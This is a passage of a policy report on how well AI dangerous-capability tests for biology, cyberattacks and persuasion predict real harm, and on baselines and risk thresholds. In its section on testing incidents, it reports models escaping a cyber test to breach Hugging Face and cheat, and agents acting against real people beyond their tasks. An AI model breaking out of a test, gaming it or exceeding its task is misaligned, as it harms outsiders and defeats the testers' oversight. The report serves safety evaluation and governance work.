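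Sceptics can answer that a bad measurement may be worse than none. Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security. A company's leaders might demand extra safeguards if they knew they were guessing, but feel reassured by a score of 98%. That is a good reason not to clear a model on test results alone, but it does little to justify ignoring a result that indicates danger.

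### What the sceptics would use instead

One proposal is to limit what developers may conclude from a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends that testers identify the threats to a result's validity and make only the claims that hold despite them. If a model failed all ten attempts at a cyberattack task, the developer could report that the model had not succeeded with those tools and that its success rate on that task was probably below 26%, but not that the model was unable to carry out cyberattacks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a reporting format for this purpose, in which evaluators state which settings and users the test represents poorly, how its scores relate to real consequences, and where that relationship is uncertain.

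Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for a "portfolio of evidence" combining benchmark scores with red-teaming, monitoring during use and formal methods (mathematical checks on a system's behaviour). OpenAI took a similar position on 3 December 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). The company combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. Fixed tests allow it to compare successive models but cover only known problems. The agents can find new problems but can't show how often they occur in practice. A portfolio helps most when its methods have different weaknesses, because three tests with the same elicitation problem could all miss the same ability.

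Yu and colleagues would also combine test results with estimates of real use. In a trial of this approach, they tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe suicide attempts that caused injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential for harm was about 14 times greater, mainly because they assumed far more teenagers used it. The estimate depends on rough usage figures and doesn't count actual injuries. The approach also brings these critics close to the expected-harm view, since they accept its method but want better measurements.

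The sceptics' position suggests releasing a model to a small group of users first, monitoring them closely and expanding access only if no serious problem appears. OpenAI found its long-running model's unwanted behaviour through this kind of limited use. But a trial that reveals no serious problems proves little about rare failures, for the same reason that ten failed attacks prove little, and trusted early users may behave very differently from criminals. The approach also works only if the developer can withdraw the model. That is impossible once anyone can download the weights, so the developer has to decide whether to publish them using the evidence available beforehand.

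## Whether test scores have predicted harm so far

Another way to judge a test is to see whether harm follows a high score. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to try this for biology, cyberattacks and persuasion. Criminals had used AI in real computer break-ins, and volunteers had given away real money after talking to a model. For biological weapons, the closest outcome anyone had measured was whether novices could do laboratory work similar to the work needed to make them.

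### Biology on paper and at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Some of the 77 worked with OpenAI's o3, which had outscored nearly all the experts at virology troubleshooting.

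Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. They got no explanation of the equipment or the methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

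Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to tell whether the models made a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could explain that gap. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. Chance is a less likely explanation for this larger gap, although people who stay in a trial may differ from those who drop out. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet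 group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with AI, with a plausible range from 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. It is most useful as evidence against a very large effect, because these results would be very surprising if the models had made novices five times as likely to succeed.

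Models from the same period helped much more with tasks outside the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The low end of the interval is about equal to the high end in the laboratory trial. The two studies measured different things, and this one had only 57 participants, but together they suggest that the models of 2025 helped novices far more with answering biology questions than with laboratory work.

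Part of the gap comes from how novices use models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The models also made mistakes that a beginner would struggle to catch. In the DNA task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but it chose correctly only about as often because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

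In a companion study to the laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. They misjudged how hard the work was and expected a 15-percentage-point benefit from AI that didn't appear. This is a reason for caution about SaferAI's method, which relies on experts to convert test scores into probabilities. But it was only one trial, and a larger one might have found some of the benefit they expected.

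Even after a careful trial, people can still disagree a lot about risk. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed in his earlier estimate of epidemic risk that AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus. The trial can't rule out that assumption, even for its own simplified tasks. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on the core tasks, but the 95% interval for that comparison allows the AI group's true success rate to be up to 2.62 times the internet group's (by coincidence, the same upper limit as before). That would be about 17% instead of 6.6%, an increase of more than ten percentage points.

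The result may also be out of date, because models have improved since mid-2025 and people have probably become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for the most capable models. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and every material, and they never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks alone. No public laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have followed. OpenAI therefore relies on question scores when it treats Astra as High for biology, without a recent measurement of how much those scores matter in laboratory work.

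### Simulated break-ins

Cyber tests come much closer to the harmful act. The Last Ones, a network simulation built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

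A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the two versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least that unevenly 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, a simulation that includes industrial control systems, are better evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and no model had done so before. Anthropic made this progress between versions of the same model, so a developer that tests only an early version may underestimate the one it releases.

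Both simulations are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond to it, and it loses nothing by setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of defenders by adding AI defenders to several simulated networks. The attacking agent achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals on networks without defenders, and between 0% and 55% on networks with them. In one simulation, it went from taking over all 16 computers to taking over none. In another, modelled on a business, it worked three times more slowly and took over 45% fewer computers.

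Several of these researchers work for a security company, which has an interest in showing that AI defences work. In some set-ups the defender controlled every machine from the start, an advantage that few real security teams would have. Some trials also ended after an hour, so a defender could win just by delaying the attacker. Even so, the results are a good reason not to apply a score from an undefended network to a defended one.

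Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulation, has some of the missing defences. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. Eleven successes in a row make a true success rate below about 76% unlikely. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, which would hardly deter a criminal who expected to steal more.

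But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits. The network's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. A set-up mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

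Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, Infosecurity Magazine reports that he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A model that succeeds in Zero Energy can probably take over many networks that nobody is monitoring, but a test of the model can't establish how many companies have such networks.

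### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Losses from cybercrime need not grow at the same rate, since criminals still have to obtain a model, choose victims and turn break-ins into money. But if the scores predict harm at all, more attacks that use AI should appear eventually, and some more did appear in the second half of 2026.

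On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects to an AI model and uses it to carry out several stages of a break-in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, healthcare organisations and many others. They stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers targeted customers of a backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 other accounts. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

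The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). OpenAI's High threshold was meant to give warning of this kind of change, since it covers models that remove the obstacles to attacking at scale. ARTEX doesn't fit the threshold exactly, because the threshold refers to reasonably well-protected targets and ARTEX works best on systems their owners have neglected. The developer removed the original program from the internet in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

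The attackers mostly did not use the models with the record scores. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI found that attackers usually connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. These were cheap and fairly capable, and they seemed to have no safeguards against requests presented as security testing. Once a model was good enough, these attackers probably cared more about its price and lack of safeguards than about a higher score. That supports Jackson and colleagues' complaint that company thresholds focus on rare feats.

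The best models' scores may still give early warning of what criminals will be able to use later. In 2025, UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and the gap was smaller in later tests. If open-weight models keep following that closely, a score that only one closed model can reach today indicates what almost anyone could use within a year. But UK AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

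The ARTEX cases don't show how much harm AI added. Some of the attackers might have broken in by hand anyway, though more slowly. Investigators can also miss AI's part in an attack, because a criminal who asks an ordinary chatbot for help may leave no sign of it on the victim's network.

It is just as easy to overcount harm from AI. Around the time of the FBI's warning, a Microsoft 365 outage, a nationwide halt to US flights and problems at large banks disrupted life for millions of Americans. Anyone who used outages to measure harm from AI would have recorded a sudden rise, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials had not linked any of these outages to ARTEX, cyberattacks or AI.

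Total cybercrime losses for 2025 and 2026 could not settle the question alone either, because they combine attacks that used AI with attacks that did not. Defenders use AI too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British government unit trying out frontier models in its own cyber defence. If AI helped both sides equally, losses could stay level while test scores rose sharply.

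### Persuasion, and a comparison with programming

Researchers can measure the effects of persuasion within minutes, so they can compare a test with an outcome more directly than in biology or cybersecurity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. On a 100-point scale, the models shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 points more than winners of a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters.

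The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. About eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, didn't close the gap. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

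People who change their ratings might not act differently, and earlier research had found that a conversation's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated. The last experiment therefore used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either a professional fundraiser or Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the increase.

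In this case a model that did well on a persuasion test also changed what people did. But persuading someone to give part of a £1 bonus to charity is much easier than defrauding them or swinging an election. The participants had also agreed to take part, while many real targets would never start the conversation. Conversations in the donation experiment typically lasted ten minutes, a long time to hold a stranger's attention online.

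The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to give. Fading would weaken propaganda, whose effect has to last until people vote, but would hardly matter to a fraudster whose victim pays during the conversation.

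In a study of ordinary programming, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps. Criminal operations have slow steps too, such as moving stolen money, so a model that nearly triples the speed of one part of a crime may increase the harm by much less.

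### When the test itself reaches real victims

In July 2026, models caused harm during testing, before anyone had decided whether to release them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, summarises OpenAI's preliminary account of their attack on Hugging Face. According to that account, the models escaped from a cybersecurity test and obtained information from Hugging Face's systems that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July.

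A week later, UK AISI discovered a problem in its own testing when its security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems. It had given the AI agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a small number of runs took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute describes this as one of several such incidents among organisations that test AI.

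The cyber scores were a fair warning in that they indicated models could break into computer networks, and in the Hugging Face incident models did break into a real company's network. But developers had planned most of their safeguards around release. Refusals, identity checks and account bans protect against outside users, and no outside users were involved in these incidents. The testers were running the models themselves, and those at the British institute had deliberately removed the filters.

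Estimates of expected harm similarly missed the danger because they assumed that harm would come from a person misusing the model. Nobody at OpenAI or the institute intended to misuse it, so the estimated probability of misuse and the estimated harm would both be close to zero, no matter how capable the model was.

An estimate that covered testing would have to include the number of test runs. If an agent goes beyond its task in a harmful way once in every 1,000 runs, a developer that carries out 5,000 runs before release should expect about five incidents in that period. The rate could easily be higher in testing than in public use, because testers remove safeguards and set tasks that involve carrying out attacks.

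AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the beginning of October. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. These precautions can make a test less realistic. For example, the institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off. Both Astra models succeeded anyway, but a weaker model might fail without internet access and succeed for an attacker who gave it access.

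### Data that would settle the question

The link between scores and outcomes is strong in some places and unknown in others, even within one domain.

| From test to outcome | Link so far | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions to laboratory work | Weak for 2025 models, unknown for 2026 models | A larger laboratory trial with current models |
| Simulated networks to break-ins at real organisations | Fairly strong, but without success rates | Records of failed and successful attempts |
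| Simulated networks to well-defended ones | Unknown | Simulations with human security teams |
| Cyber scores to total losses | Unknown | Losses from similar attacks with and without AI |
| Persuasion tests to small, immediate decisions | Strong in one experiment | Trials with people's own money |
| Persuasion tests to fraud or election results | Unknown | Studies outside paid surveys |
| Cyber scores to incidents during testing | Unknown | Numbers of runs and incidents from every tester |

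If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a new biology trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. That is around four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured progress through the steps, since many more people complete the early ones. They would also need current models with the safety filters off.

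For cyberattacks, the most useful figure would be the share of attempts that succeed with and without AI. Insurers and the companies that respond to breaches see many attacks and could record whether the attacker seemed to use AI, which model, and how far the attack got. Data on failed attempts would be the hardest to collect.

Testers can gather some of the evidence themselves. Mathur reports that AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The results should help separate a model's ability to get in from its ability to spread once inside. Adding a human security team would show whether the model could do either before the team stopped it.

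Incidents during testing should be the easiest to study because developers and institutes already have the records. They would need to publish how many tests they ran, including the uneventful ones, under what conditions, and how many times an agent went beyond its task. Without the total, several incidents in one summer could mean that such failures are common, or that they are very rare and testers now run an enormous number of tests.

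## Which baseline to use and how much risk to accept

Even with complete records of attacks and incidents, a developer would have to decide what to compare a new model with and how much risk to accept. The choice of baseline alone can change the conclusion. In an invented trial, 20% of novices complete a laboratory procedure with the help of a new model. The table compares that result with four baselines.

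| Baseline | Success at the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | 4% | 16 percentage points |
| A search engine | 8% | 12 points |
| The best models already released | 18% | 2 points |
| A competitor's model without safeguards | 21% | −1 point |

If the developer had promised to release only models that add less than five points, it would withhold this model under the first two baselines and release it under the last two.

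Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish "pre-AI" baselines, such as the technology of 2023, from "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently specify which kind they use, so a reader told that a model provides "no significant uplift" may not know whether it is harmless or just no more dangerous than earlier models.

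### The case for counting only what a model adds

If anyone can already download a model that explains how to break into a network, withholding a similar one prevents little crime and deprives honest users of a useful tool. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with downloadable weights. A release adds minimal risk if it only offers what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

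Marginal risk is also easier to measure, because researchers can run an uplift study without knowing how many terrorists there are or how often they succeed. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) accept marginal risk as a generally sensible approach for this kind of reason, but object to some of its uses.

European transport regulators use a similar idea called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. This is stricter than an AI developer's test for "significant" uplift, which allows small increases in risk.

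### Five releases that each pass

Small increases can add up. In another hypothetical case, developers release five models in a row, each raising the risk of a serious attack by 10% over the previous level. Every developer uses the same test, which rejects any model that raises the risk by more than 15%.

| Release | Risk (start = 100) | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
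| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |

All five models pass, but the risk ends up 61% higher than where it began (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Three more such releases would raise it to more than double the original level. If five different companies released the models, each could truthfully say that it had added only 10%. Alaga and Chen warn that every model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

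With a fixed baseline, the same 15% test would have stopped the second release. But a sixth model that added no risk would also fail, and blocking it would leave the total at 161. Lowering the total would require restricting the models already in use. Alaga and Chen therefore recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer needs the marginal figure to know how much its own release would change the risk, and the absolute figure to know whether the total has become intolerable.

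*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget, which sets acceptable limits on the risk that each component of an AI system contributes. Governments could extend the idea to a series of releases. If they allowed a total rise in risk of 30%, the first two models in the example would use 21 points and the third would exceed the budget. Governments would then have to decide who gets the remaining nine points. A developer that released early would also have an advantage over one that waited.

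Marginal risk can also look small when the total risk is very high. A discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If these are risks of causing the same catastrophe, the overall chance is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and it would still be 96% if one developer stopped. Each developer could therefore claim to add only 3.2 percentage points of risk, despite having an 80% chance of causing the catastrophe.

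The choice of baseline should depend partly on whether developers can reverse a mistake. Nobody can withdraw downloaded weights, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the last. A comparison made at release also misses later changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that users can weaken a model's protections through further training, so a model that matched its baseline at launch may not match it a month later.

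### When the baseline is a competitor

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, allowed for comparison with other developers' models.

| Company | How other models could affect its decision |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
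| Google DeepMind | It might lower its security level if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | It rated a model critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It measured uplift over other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It measured uplift over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

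These clauses had grown broader. In 2023 Anthropic had reserved the option for an "extreme emergency" and promised to consult governments first. By October 2024 another developer's weaker safeguards could be enough to justify using it, although Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. But if a company keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer, their strength still depends on what that developer does.

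The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when a similar model has none. To rely on this argument, a company must establish that the other model is as capable and less protected. Developers find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model had definitely passed the relevant threshold. A company knows less about a competitor's model, because competitors keep some of their safeguards secret.

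The company must also show that the total risk would stay the same. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions: criminals know about the less protected model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the third unlikely to hold, because one model may be strong where the other is weak.

The argument fails more clearly for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault reaches more patients. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its operators' control, adding a second with an independent 1% chance nearly doubles the risk that at least one escapes.

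Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have become ill even without its negligence, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. Judging each company only by what it adds can excuse all of them for a harm they caused together.

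### How aviation and nuclear power set limits

Other industries also set limits that don't depend on competitors' behavior. US aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one every 114,155 years for an aircraft flying continuously.

Because the limit is a rate, the expected number of failures still grows with use. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at the limit would average one such failure every 20 years. If it flew twice as much, it would average one every ten years, even though each flight was as safe as before. A limit for each AI model would have the same weakness, since ten models at the limit could together carry about ten times the risk of one.

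British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator might have to spend £2 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm, but not £500 million. Critics call the rule vague and say it can discourage innovation.

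US nuclear regulators use numerical safety goals to help decide which requirements to impose on plants in general. Operators then follow those requirements, so nobody has to calculate the chance of a disaster before every routine decision.

Regulators often set several limits for fatal accidents, with lower probabilities for worse ones. For example, they might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once in 10,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 only once in ten million years. The second accident kills 100 times as many people but has to be 1,000 times rarer. Regulators who set limits this way are judging that one huge disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths.

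AI developers have no agreed equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk among the weaknesses of company frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

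Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend an arrangement close to that of the US nuclear regulators. A developer should first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They consider risk thresholds better in principle, because harm is what society cares about, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine release decisions directly.

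Here is how that could work with invented figures. A regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a deliberate outbreak. Specialists estimate that one person with access to the model will attempt an attack every five years, and that someone who masters the laboratory work has a 5% chance of causing an outbreak. The model can then raise the success rate in the laboratory by ten percentage points before it reaches the limit:

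0.2 attempts a year × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.001

The developer adopts ten points as its capability threshold and tests each model against it, so it does not have to argue about the number of terrorists every time it finishes a model. If the specialists later conclude that there will be one attempt a year, the threshold falls to two points.

A risk threshold chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a finished model and decide that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. The company can also apply the same limit on expected deaths to different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Without such a limit, it might unknowingly accept 100 times more risk from one than from the other.

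However, a company could reach a more convenient threshold in the example by assuming one attempt every ten years. The threshold may also be too small to test, since the 2025 laboratory trial of novices could not rule out an increase of ten points, let alone two. For reasons like these, Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

Raman and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by adding a margin of safety. They want developers to set "good, not perfect" thresholds early. They also suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of the plausible range instead of the average. In the laboratory trial's combined analysis, novices with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a range up to 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the average would be below it but the upper end would exceed it, and Raman and colleagues would then ask for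 a larger trial.

They also suggest that a model intended for open release should stay well below the level of human experts, perhaps at half that level, and that some thresholds should ignore safeguards because users can get around them. Ignoring safeguards is sensible for downloadable weights, but harder to defend for a model on a company's own servers, where identity checks and monitoring may prevent much of the misuse.

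Their idea of intolerable risk is broader than the one in most company frameworks. It covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, as well as inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social values. It therefore includes slow damage, such as discrimination against large numbers of people, that a search for single disasters would miss. But this breadth makes it hard to set a numerical limit, because people can count deaths from an outbreak but may disagree about whether a change in values is a harm at all.

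### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. This gives developers a shared threshold for severity. Without one, each developer could choose its own, as xAI did when it set its threshold at more than 100 deaths.

But neither law sets an acceptable probability, which a risk threshold needs in addition to the marker. One developer might accept a 1 in 100 chance per year of an attack that kills 60 people, and another only 1 in 1,000,000. The first would be accepting 10,000 times more risk of the same catastrophe.

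Legislators could not complete it by adding a single probability either. An attack that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills 60 million both exceed 50 deaths, but a society might tolerate a probability of the first that would be reckless for the second. A sliding scale like the one for industrial accidents would fit better, starting at 50 deaths. Legislators would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model, each company or all AI models together. If it applied to each model, developers could still produce the five-release series without exceeding it.

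### Who could choose the probability

Scientists can estimate the chance of an outbreak, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide what chance other people should accept. Developers have a weaker claim to decide, because they earn money from a release while strangers bear most of the harm. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate decision-makers. Raman and colleagues also want governments to set acceptable levels of harm, after consulting people with expertise beyond AI. They want developers to keep their models within those levels.

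An elected legislature could choose the probability itself or ask a regulator to propose one and consult the public. Koessler and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator as a precedent for public consultation. The legislature would have to weigh the harm against benefits such as new medicines, decide how much developers should spend on safeguards, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Ziosi and colleagues warn that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to these choices because it does not handle great uncertainty, or harms that have no price, well.

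A national government has a good claim to choose how much risk to accept for its own citizens, but an engineered pathogen would also kill people who had no vote in that country. This is the best argument for an international limit, at least for the worst harms. The 27 nations that promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds have accepted the need for such a limit.

Until governments choose how much risk is acceptable, developers accept some level of risk with every release, whether or not they have calculated it. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now. If a company published a provisional limit, outsiders could object to it before the next release.

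## Whether companies' thresholds can be put on one scale

Even if every developer published a limit, outsiders could compare those limits only if the developers measured the same thing. Anterola and colleagues tried to put companies' thresholds on one scale for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. For each, they looked for a minimum threshold and a shared procedure for checking whether a model has crossed it. They arrived at one rule for cyberattacks and another for AI research, but none for biological weapons.

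### What the companies promised on cyberattacks

| Company | Level | What puts a model at this level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It removes obstacles to attacking at scale, by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of important flaws | None stated |
| OpenAI | Critical | It exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None stated |
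| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | It helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | None | It had listed cyber operations without settling a threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026 | None |

OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting that document in August 2026. It still used the Critical level in November. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate risk tiers for cyber offence, so a full comparison would have to cover both documents.

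Anterola and colleagues quote a September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. The version published in April, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the same wording on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues also rely on versions of Anthropic's policy up to 3.2, but the company had moved to version 3.4 by July.

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's thresholds as describing ability and Google DeepMind's as describing harm, while the Frontier Model Forum puts Google DeepMind's under ability. Both readings have some basis, because Google DeepMind calls its levels "capability levels" but defines this one by its consequences. A tester can check OpenAI's High level by running the model against a reasonably well-protected network. To check Google DeepMind's, the tester also has to estimate how much harm attackers would do with the model, and the company gives no figure for "severe".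 A model could therefore reach High without reaching Google DeepMind's level.

The Frontier Model Forum says its members are converging on two scenarios: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out serious attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. Their thresholds still agree only loosely. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold concerned someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking, while Meta had one for an automated break-in to a fully updated company network, whatever the attacker's skill.

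### From ability to dollars

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much damage a given ability would add in a year. They adapt SaferAI's six-step method and multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the damage per success.

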